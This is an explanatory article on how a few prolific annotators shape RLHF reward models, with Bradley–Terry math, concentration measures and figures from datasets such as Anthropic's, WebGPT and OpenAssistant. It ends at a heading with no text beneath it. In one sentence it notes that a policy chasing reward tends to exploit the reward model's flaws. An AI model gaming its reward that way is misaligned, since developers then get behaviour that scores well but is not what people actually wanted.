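# How a Few Annotators Shape Reward Models, and How Their Influence Is Detected

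## How annotators' choices become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers show people, called annotators, two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Each recorded choice is a comparison. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to thousands of comparisons, so that it gives any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it. Then they train the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, to produce answers with high scores.

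Annotators rarely do equal amounts of work. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues report that about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data the team was collecting at Anthropic. How much those people's habits can affect the reward model depends first on the arithmetic of training.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and usually then fine-tune it on example answers that people or stronger models have written. RLHF comes after this and uses comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual reason for using comparisons: picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have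 no single correct answer to imitate.

AI systems now make many of these choices too. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the method, that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown. But people still make some of the choices. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, mentions workers who improve the models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training text.

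### From a choice to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a comparison. In the prompt, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology and includes a draft. The other advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. An annotator prefers the first, and the dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

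The reward model is usually a language model itself, with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. To learn scores from choices, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $z=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ is the gap between two answers' scores, the model sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

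$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. One can derive the formula by assuming that each answer has a true value, which random noise distorts whenever somebody judges it. The standard model therefore treats disagreement between two people as noise, even when they reliably want different things.

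Training then consists of adjusting the scores until the recorded choices look as probable as possible. For a single comparison the penalty, or loss, is $-\log\sigma$ of the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. With equal scores it is 0.69, and with the rejected answer 2 points ahead it is 2.13. The loss for the whole dataset is the average over all $n$ comparisons:

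$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{\text{chosen}})-r(x_i,y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

### An average over comparisons, not people

In that formula, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and no symbol represents who made them. This omission is not a textbook simplification. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) defines a training example as exactly the three items above, with no field for the annotator. The sample loss code in *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject takes a plain mean over the comparisons. Bai and colleagues also collected ratings of how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer, but they used the ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight".

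The consequence becomes visible if one sorts the same sum by annotator. Let annotator $a$ have made $n_a$ of the comparisons, and let $L_a$ be the average loss on those alone. Then

$$L = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,L_a .$$

Each annotator's weight is their share of the data, $n_a/n$. Someone who made 8% of the comparisons has 80 times the weight of someone who made 0.1%, even if nobody chose this weighting. To weight all $m$ annotators equally, a developer must replace $n_a/n$ with $1/m$, which requires knowing who made each comparison. Pooled training fits one reward model to all the comparisons without that information. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) class the annotator's identity as "hidden context" because it affects the choices but is never given to the reward model as input.

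Developers sometimes balance the weight of prompts rather than annotators. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the training data had several answers to each prompt, and ranking $K$ answers produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairs (36 pairs for nine answers). The team divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs so that prompts with many pairs would not dominate. But an annotator who handled ten times as many prompts as a colleague still has ten times the weight.

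A comparison's influence on the result depends on more than its weight in the average. Each comparison moves the scores in proportion to the probability the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice, so the thousandth repetition of a well-learned preference moves them very little, while a choice that contradicts the current scores moves them a lot.

### From scores to behaviour

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to raise its average score, minus a penalty for straying from the model they started with:

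$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the one's distribution over answers has moved from the other's. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that chases the score without restraint tends to exploit its flaws. If the training reached its optimum exactly, the new policy would be

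$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

So a gap in score turns into a multiplier on how often the policy gives one answer rather than another. With $\beta=1$, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by 2.7. With $\beta=0.5$ it multiplies them by 7.4. A modest lean in the reward model can come out as a strong habit in the policy, depending on how loosely the developers set the penalty. (Some methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. They start from the same three-part records.)

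*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small-scale experiment that covered the whole process, from annotators' choices to training a policy. The researchers collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people, who chose between explanations of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Each person made about ten comparisons on average, which would be a very even spread if most people made about that many. The researchers fitted five small Bradley–Terry networks to the choices, froze the networks and averaged their scores. The policy then generated eight candidate explanations per text, and each candidate's average score served as its reward.

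### A worked example, and how to measure concentration

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 comparisons between a long answer and a short one. Annotator A made 800 of them and picked the long answer 90% of the time. Annotators B to E made 50 each and picked the long answer 40% of the time. Four of the five annotators therefore picked the short answer more often than the long one, but the long answer wins in 800 of the 1,000 comparisons (720 from A and 20 from each of the others).

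Annotator concentration is the degree to which a few annotators supply most of the comparisons. The simplest measure is the share supplied by the top $k$ annotators. In the example, the top annotator supplied 80% and the top two supplied 85%. This measure is easy to understand, but the choice of $k$ is arbitrary, and it doesn't show how the rest of the work is divided among the other annotators.

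The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, takes in the whole distribution. For $m$ annotators with workloads $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and mean workload $\bar{x}$, the discrete form, as *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) gives it in a study of a cryptocurrency network, is

$$G=\frac{1}{2m^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j| .$$

Only the eight pairs that include A, counting both orders, contribute to the sum. Each has a difference of 750, so the sum is 6,000. The denominator is $2\times25\times200=10{,}000$, and $G=0.6$. For comparison outside preference data, *TORQUE* (2020), a reading-comprehension dataset, reports 0.42 among its annotators. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports 0.941 among volunteers recording Pashto speech.

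The effective number of annotators is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of the comparisons. If one annotator has a share of 0.8 and four others have 0.05 each, the squares add up to 0.65, and the effective number is $1/0.65\approx1.54$. The sum of squares is also the chance that two comparisons drawn at random (with replacement) come from the same person. If people's tastes vary independently around some average, these five annotators estimate that average about as precisely as one and a half people with equal workloads would.

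| How the work is divided | Top share | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, equally | 20% | 0 | 5 |
| The example | 80% | 0.6 | 1.54 |
| Five people, one does everything | 100% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Two people, equally | 50% | 0 | 2 |

The last row shows why the Gini coefficient is not enough on its own. It measures inequality only among the people who took part, so a dataset annotated by two people who split the work evenly scores zero. It also cannot reach 1 in a small pool, as the third row shows.

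A distribution like A's can arise without anyone planning it. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) observes that moderate imbalance is likely whenever a study doesn't limit how many items each person annotates, and that many platforms, including Amazon's Mechanical Turk, set no limit by default.

### Prolific, unusual, or wrong

None of these measures depends on which answers the annotators chose. If A picked the long answer 40% of the time, like everyone else, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.6 and the effective number still 1.54, but the pooled data would also show 40%. In the example, A both supplies many labels and has unusual preferences, but either can occur without the other. We cannot tell from the percentages whether A also makes errors.

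There is little reason to expect prolific annotators to be careless. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) compared workers' markings of disease names with experts' and found a weak positive correlation between the amount of work a person did and its quality. The 23 workers who completed at least 100 abstracts averaged 0.791 on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.764 for all workers. The task had right answers, so the result is only suggestive for questions of taste.

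Carelessness and taste affect reward scores differently. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models an inattentive person as someone who picks either answer with equal probability, even when one comes from a clearly stronger model. Such random choices pull every predicted probability towards 50% and shrink the gaps between scores, whereas a steady taste pushes the scores in one direction. In principle, one can tell the two apart by asking the same person the same question twice, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes consistency checks of this kind. It also notes that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass these checks while answering a different question from a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

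Annotators may honestly prefer an answer that is wrong. In the experiment on explanations, some pairs about AI-written texts had one explanation pointing towards an AI author and the other towards a human. Participants preferred the correct one only 50.8% of the time, so the reward model could learn almost nothing about correctness from their choices.

### When annotators also write the prompts

In Bai and colleagues' interface, an annotator typed a message, received two answers, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. A prolific annotator therefore chooses the topics of many of the reward model's training comparisons as well as the preferred answers. Someone who writes mostly about gardening may supply nearly all the comparisons on that topic, and because other annotators have their own conversations, there may be no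 second opinion on the same pair.

Having the same person write prompts and judge the answers also makes annotators harder to compare. If A often asks for detailed explanations, a 90% rate of choosing long answers might reflect A's questions rather than a taste for length. (The example avoids this problem by assuming that all five judged the same sort of prompts.) Separating the two jobs would help, and Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers at all, partly because people may reward a model for agreeing with them. But the jobs are hard to separate in practice because somebody has to choose an answer before a conversation of several turns can continue.

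### What annotators are for

Whether A is a problem depends on what the developers wanted from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative group of the public might.

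If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the only test is whether they agree with the designers, and B to E should be dropped if the designers like long answers. The InstructGPT team worked roughly this way, using 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. If annotators provide evidence about facts, A's 80% share is harmless as long as A knows the subject. If they provide evidence about what people in general prefer, the same share is a sampling fault however careful A is, as it would be in a poll where one respondent filled in four-fifths of the forms. If annotators are instead treated as having authority, the objection goes further. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority just by being an annotator, because that authority belongs to a representative group. By that standard, A's share would be too large even if A agreed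 with the other four about everything.

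## Published records of how unevenly the work is shared

Annotator A is invented, but about 20 people working for Anthropic together supplied the same share of a real dataset as A did alone. Developers have published a few figures on how much work individual annotators did, mostly in the methods sections and appendices of papers about other subjects. None of these figures comes with a test of how the split affected the model, and developers state the busiest annotators' share for only two of the datasets below.

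### Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

Bai and colleagues first recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, inviting only US-based workers with the platform's "master" qualification. They then evaluated only the most prolific annotators, roughly 20 people who had produced 80% of the data, by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. The team put those whose work it liked on a list of "select" workers, who stayed with the project throughout.

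The 80% figure describes the data at the time of this vetting. The final share may have been higher, because the team chose whom to keep working with only from annotators who were already prolific. It may instead have been lower, because the team also hired people through Upwork, a freelancing site. Bai and colleagues say that the mix of annotators changed during the project, but they give no later figure.

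The same passage of the paper gives a second 80% figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. Mechanical Turk workers as a whole supplied about 80% of the datasets because they produced data much faster than people on Upwork. This figure measures the split between the two hiring platforms and doesn't measure how evenly individuals shared the work.

The effective number of annotators is highest if the 20 people who accounted for 80% of the data divided that share equally. Each then had 4%, and their squared shares alone add up to 0.032. The effective number was therefore at most 1/0.032, or about 31, however many other people shared the remaining 20%. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a newer dataset called Community Alignment, lists 115 annotators for the public version of Anthropic's data.

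The team selected annotators for their writing and did not filter them on the quality of their choices. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations with a model would also judge its answers better. When they later checked about 320 test comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points either way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor compared with similar projects, but they suspect the sample was unlucky because the reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

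Careless choices, close calls and a steady difference in taste could all produce a number like 63%. The largest reward model, which had learned only from the annotators' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This suggests that part of the disagreement was random, because random errors tend to cancel out when a model is fitted to many choices, while a taste shared by the prolific annotators would not. One plausible example of such a taste, mentioned in the paper, is that annotators often preferred answers containing broken web links, despite the instruction that "lying isn't helpful". But nobody has published a breakdown showing whether the 20 busiest annotators did this more than the rest.

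Annotators' influence depends on what they chose as well as how much data they produced, so 80% of the data does not mean 80% of the influence. If the 20 annotators had the same preferences as everyone else, removing them would have made the reward model noisier without shifting it in any particular direction.

### Five people and half of WebGPT's data

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues report in *WebGPT* that 56 people supplied its training data, ten from Upwork and 46 from the data company Surge AI, and that the top five contributors supplied around half of it.

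"Data" here covers 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations. In each demonstration, a person used the browser to research and write an answer. The published figure doesn't separate the two, so the top five may have made more or less than half of the comparisons. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations and then built the reward model from that fine-tuned model, so someone who made many demonstrations could in principle have affected the reward model without making any comparisons.

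A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. If the top five did both in the usual proportions, they averaged about 2,800 tasks and roughly 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. The other 51 people averaged about 270 tasks. Everyone earned an hourly wage, so per-task pay, which rewards speed, cannot fully explain the concentration. Some people left early. The team sent three surveys to everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks and received only 41 responses in total. Unless many people ignored the surveys, far fewer than 56 were working at any one time.

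The combined share of the top annotators doesn't determine how unevenly the work was divided. If the top five did 10% each and the others divided the rest equally, the effective number of annotators was about 18. If one person did 46% and everyone else did about 1% each, it was under 5. Both cases are consistent with the figures Nakano and colleagues published.

Their vetting was stricter than Anthropic's. Candidates did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the work by hand. The researchers also labeled about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to all the annotators. The researchers agreed with the annotators 74% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time (a neutral answer against a non-neutral one counted as half an agreement). If the annotators had shared a strong habit that the researchers lacked, they should have agreed noticeably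 more with one another than with the researchers, and they didn't. The average could still hide one unusual annotator among the five.

The 74% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 63%, because strict instructions can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. WebGPT's annotators had a seven-step procedure and a list of criteria in order of priority, while Bai and colleagues largely let people decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

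### OpenAssistant's power users

OpenAssistant was an open project in which volunteers wrote both sides of conversations and rated and ranked the replies. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. The average says little about how the work was shared, because a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented. They chart the distribution but don't state what share the most active volunteers contributed, so there is no published figure to compare with those for Anthropic and WebGPT.

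The website encouraged volunteers to do a lot of work by awarding points for tasks and ranking people on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points depended on how other volunteers judged the work, so doing many tasks did not guarantee a high rank.

Information about the volunteers comes from a survey on OpenAssistant's Discord server, which 270 people answered. The survey is apparently the source of the figures of 89.1% male and a median age of 26. Kilcher and colleagues note that active contributors were more likely to respond. Because those contributors also produced more of the data, the survey may describe the dataset better than a perfectly representative sample of all 13,500 volunteers would. Publicity also affected the mix of languages. OpenAssistant's data card lists 43,061 messages in Spanish and 71,956 in English, and Kilcher and colleagues credit the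 high Spanish count to prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community who promoted the project.

Several volunteers ranked each set of replies in OpenAssistant, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method. This limited how much any one person could change a merged ranking, but it didn't limit the influence people had by writing replies. That influence was considerable, because OpenAssistant trained its reward models on rankings of replies that people had written. A power user could write many of the candidate replies and then help rank other people's.

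### Datasets that spread the work

PRISM, a preference dataset from 2024, instead spread the work across about 1,500 people in 75 countries. It contains 27,172 comparisons, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives a median of 19 per person. Half of the participants made at least 19 comparisons each, and those 750 people together supplied more than 14,000, over half of the dataset. This rules out a split like Anthropic's, with 20 people supplying 80%.

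An even split of the work does not make the participants representative. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the US or the UK and over 65% were white. PRISM also has only one annotator per prompt, so when two annotators chose differently, we cannot be sure whether their preferences differed or only their prompts.

Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, was partly a response to these limits. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 per person. Some annotators did many more, but the busiest completed 249 conversations of two to four choices each, which is at most about 1,000 comparisons, or 0.4% of the dataset. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's preferences on the same prompt.

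Annotators for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, and those over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help over live video. The team removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. Some of these checks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. In others, auditors graded the annotators' written explanations. All the explanations had to be in English, which probably made it harder to recruit less educated people outside the English-speaking world. Anthropic's team had also selected people on their writing, but Community Alignment's auditors graded the reasons people gave for a choice, which is a more direct check of their judgment.

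*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's dataset of the same name used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with three to five independent judgments for each of 40,476 samples. That is an average of roughly 19 to 32 judgments per person, not counting samples that the team discarded. Wang and colleagues don't discuss how much individual annotators differed from that average, and the spread can't be worked out from the totals.

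Their filtering reduces the influence of an unusual annotator, however many samples that person labels. For each sample, they kept the three judgments that agreed most with one another, and they discarded the sample if even those three were far apart. This removes honest minority preferences along with mistakes. As they acknowledge, their high agreement score (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) is also partly a result of the filtering.

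The dataset also shows that annotators can share a habit even when none of them labels a large share of the data. Scale AI managed the annotators for the general, science and coding samples, about 80% of the total, and a company called Translated managed those for the multilingual samples. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's tended to rate the two answers as close to equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to judge more firmly, though the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If training is the explanation, thousands of people brought the same habit to the data, and counting them greatly overstates the number of independent opinions.

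| Dataset | People | Size | What is known about the split | Annotator identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | About 20 people supplied about 80% when the team vetted them | None |
| WebGPT | 56 | 21,548 comparisons, 6,209 demonstrations | Top 5 supplied around 50% of both combined | – |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | 161,443 messages, 461,292 quality ratings | "Power users" supplied a significant share | For authors of messages (second release) |
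| PRISM | About 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | Median of 19 comparisons | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | Median of 67 comparisons, maximum of 249 conversations | Yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | 40,476 samples | 3–5 people per sample | – |

PLURAL itself, the dataset of Agarwal and colleagues, is an odd case that I would hesitate to put in the same table.

This dataset draws on 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries, who answered a social survey and never saw a pair of AI answers. Language models turned their survey replies into about 500,000 simulated comparisons, divided almost exactly evenly among the respondents by design. But three language models wrote all the prompts and answers, so any patterns in their writing run through the whole dataset.

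### Who can check

Outsiders need annotator identifiers to measure how unevenly the work in a public dataset was shared, and Anthropic's release has none. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven datasets for features that predict which answer people choose. In Anthropic's data, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised an answer's win rate by 7 points, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14. Readers can't tell from the public data whether most of the annotators had these preferences or whether they came mainly from the 20 busiest.

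PRISM and Community Alignment do link each person's judgments to one another. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses PRISM's stable codes to adjust reward scores for individual annotators, and Movva and colleagues estimate separate preferences for individual annotators in Community Alignment. Such codes need not reveal names. Community Alignment's team told annotators that it aimed to collect data that nobody could trace back to an individual, and asked them to leave personal details out of their prompts.

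OpenAssistant's releases only partly show how the work was shared. Raj groups the messages in the second release by author, so each person's messages can be counted. The ranks in the first release are already merged across annotators, so they can't be traced to individuals. For HelpSteer2, the predecessor of NVIDIA's dataset, Raj groups the scores by prompt instead of by person, which suggests that there was no usable annotator code.

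### Current models

Both published top shares come from projects finished by 2022, so they are poor evidence of how laboratories work now. People still do some of the annotation. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists for it, directly or through vendors. The recent Anthropic documents mentioned in the previous section refer to preference data but give no headcount or shares.

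Companies have also become less open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 index had new criteria and new companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also fell. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The criteria cover a company's top five sources of newly commissioned human data and the instructions it gave to workers. Even full disclosure on these points could fail to show whether a few people did most of the work, since a company can name its five largest vendors without knowing how each vendor's staff divided it.

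Annotation work at the leading laboratories could be less concentrated now than in 2022 if they buy from vendors with thousands of annotators, as NVIDIA did. It could also be more concentrated within particular subjects. NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree for science samples and work experience in software engineering for coding samples, and narrower requirements leave fewer people to share the work.

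## What theory says one annotator can do to a pooled reward model

Researchers can use theory to calculate, under stated assumptions, how an uneven split of comparisons among annotators would change the resulting reward model. If annotator A made 800 of 1,000 comparisons and annotators B to E made the rest, the calculation takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Researchers have tested little of this theory on real annotators, and most of their experiments simulate people's objectives or examine finished reward models.

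### From an 80% win rate to a reward gap

Write $\Delta$ for the long answer's score minus the short answer's. The long answer won 800 of the 1,000 comparisons, so the average loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -0.8\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad L'(\Delta)=\sigma(\Delta)-0.8 .$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta)=0.8$, which gives $\Delta=\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4\approx1.39$. Any reward model flexible enough to fit any gap will converge to this value. More comparisons from the same five people in the same proportions would only make the estimate more precise.

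If each person counted equally, the long answer would win $(0.9+4\times0.4)/5=50\%$ of the time and the gap would be zero. Without A, the gap would be $\ln(0.4/0.6)\approx-0.41$, and the short answer would lead.

The same sum works for any share. If A supplies a fraction $s$ of the comparisons, then

$$p_{\text{pooled}} = p_{\text{others}} + s\,(p_A-p_{\text{others}}).$$

Annotator A shifts the pooled win rate by A's share of the data multiplied by the difference between A's win rate and everyone else's. Here that is $0.8\times0.5$, or 40 percentage points.

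Pooled training averages people's choices rather than the strength of their preferences. Training on A's data alone would give a reward gap of $\ln 9\approx2.20$, and training on any one of the others' data would give $-0.41$. The average of these five gaps is 0.12, slightly in favour of the long answer, whereas averaging the five people's choices gives an exact tie. "Counting everyone equally" could therefore mean either average, and choosing between them requires deciding whether a strong preference should count for more than a weak one.

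### From the gap to the policy

At the training optimum, the policy is the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show why in a few lines. For a single prompt, divide the objective by $\beta$, which doesn't move the maximum, and write $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$. The objective becomes

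$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right] = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. The policy has no effect on $Z$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is $\pi^*$.

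In the example, training multiplies the starting odds of the long answer by $e^{1.39/\beta}$, which is $4^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$ and even starting odds, the odds of the long answer rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

| Comparisons used | Long answer wins | Gap | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.5 | Policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, pooled | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
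| All, each person equal | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B to E only | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 31% | 2% |

Xiao and colleagues point out that the policy reproduces the reward model's percentages only when $\beta=1$ and the starting odds are even. When $\beta$ is below 1, the policy exaggerates the lead of whichever answer is ahead. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, it almost never gives the less popular answer. In the pooled row, the less popular answer would be the one that four of the five annotators usually picked.

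The starting model can also outweigh the annotators. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, a small open model, it often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect this happens because the answers differ in length, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If the starting odds of a long answer are 1 to 1,000, increasing them sixteenfold still leaves its probability below 2%. So A's taste changes behaviour most where the starting model gave both answers similar probabilities.

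All of this describes an ideal optimum that real training usually doesn't reach. Reward models also often overfit, and a $\beta$ other than 1 may then partly correct the scores instead of distorting them.

### When concentration does little harm

If A's taste matched the others', the last term in the formula for the pooled win rate would be zero whatever A's share. The gap and the policy would then be the same as if A had never taken part.

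The developers can also correct for an unusual taste if the other four judged the same kinds of prompt and the records include annotator identifiers. They can give each person a fifth of the total weight and get the 50% result, though the estimate will be noisier. They can also fit the reward model with and without A and see whether anything important changes.

### Topics that only one person covers

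Now suppose only A asks about gardening. A's share on that topic is 100%, and reweighting can't lower it because B through E made no gardening comparisons that could be given more weight. The dataset would be the same whether the other four shared A's taste for long gardening answers or hated them, so no method that relies on it alone can tell which is true.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe this problem in terms of causal inference. They treat the prompt and its two answers like a treatment in a medical trial, and the annotator's choice like the outcome. To predict how one kind of person would respond to one kind of text, researchers need overlap, meaning that every kind of person has some chance of judging every kind of text. There is less overlap when people write their own prompts, because the same trait can affect both what they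 ask and which answer they choose. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon more than other people would.

Researchers simulated an extreme case, in which the criterion always matched the type of prompt, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Other researchers had added synthetic labels to the data so that every pair had a judgment on both criteria. Three different reward models did well on matching test cases, but all three scored just below 55% on mismatched ones, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as more mismatched cases were mixed into training, and also with a design that separated reading the text from judging it. The simulation used two objectives rather than individual annotators, and the reward models received the objective as an input, which a developer usually doesn't have.

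Partial overlap is also harmful. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar increased the correlation between an answer's truthfulness and its obedience to instructions in the training data, then tested the reward models on answers where the two tended to diverge. Accuracy on these answers fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9.

A reward model can sometimes make up for the missing gardening judgments by generalising. If B to E dislike long answers on every other topic, it may score long gardening answers lower too. That works only if their taste for length doesn't depend on the topic, which the dataset can't confirm. Preferences about length often do vary, since people want a summary to be more concise than a short story. The dependable fix is to have other people judge a sample of A's gardening prompts.

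### What pooling does when people disagree

When there are only two answers to compare, pooled training reduces to the percentage of annotators who prefer each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more, a reward model trained on the pooled choices of people who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

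*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by their actual win rate, averaged over possible opponents. At the optimum, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so it also means a higher actual average.

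The Borda rule tends to favour answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. It also ignores how strong each person's preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, while the minority who need the grants would benefit a great deal from the information. A reward model trained on their pooled preferences gives answers that include it lower scores, even though including it would do more good on average.

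Giving every annotator equal weight wouldn't solve this, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value. Pooling still ranks answers correctly when disagreement behaves like noise that affects every answer equally. Ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage, because a system that favored whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

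In pooled data, a "randomly drawn annotator" is really the annotator of a randomly drawn comparison, so people who label more are drawn more often. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, pooled training affects each person's welfare exactly as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery draws an annotator with a probability equal to their share of the labelling on that question, and follows their choice. In the example, it draws A four times out of five.

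The result holds only if preferences are linear in known features and the questions in use resemble those in training. It also assumes that the deployed model picks between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts. A policy trained with $\beta=0.5$ violates this assumption by giving the long answer 94% of the time instead of the predicted 80%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted preferences for 2,387 real annotators from the Community Alignment dataset and calculated how each would fare under pooled training. Some would fare worse than if the model chose between answers at random. Annotation work in that dataset is spread widely, so disagreement alone can leave people badly served even when no annotator dominates.

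### Annotators who misreport on purpose

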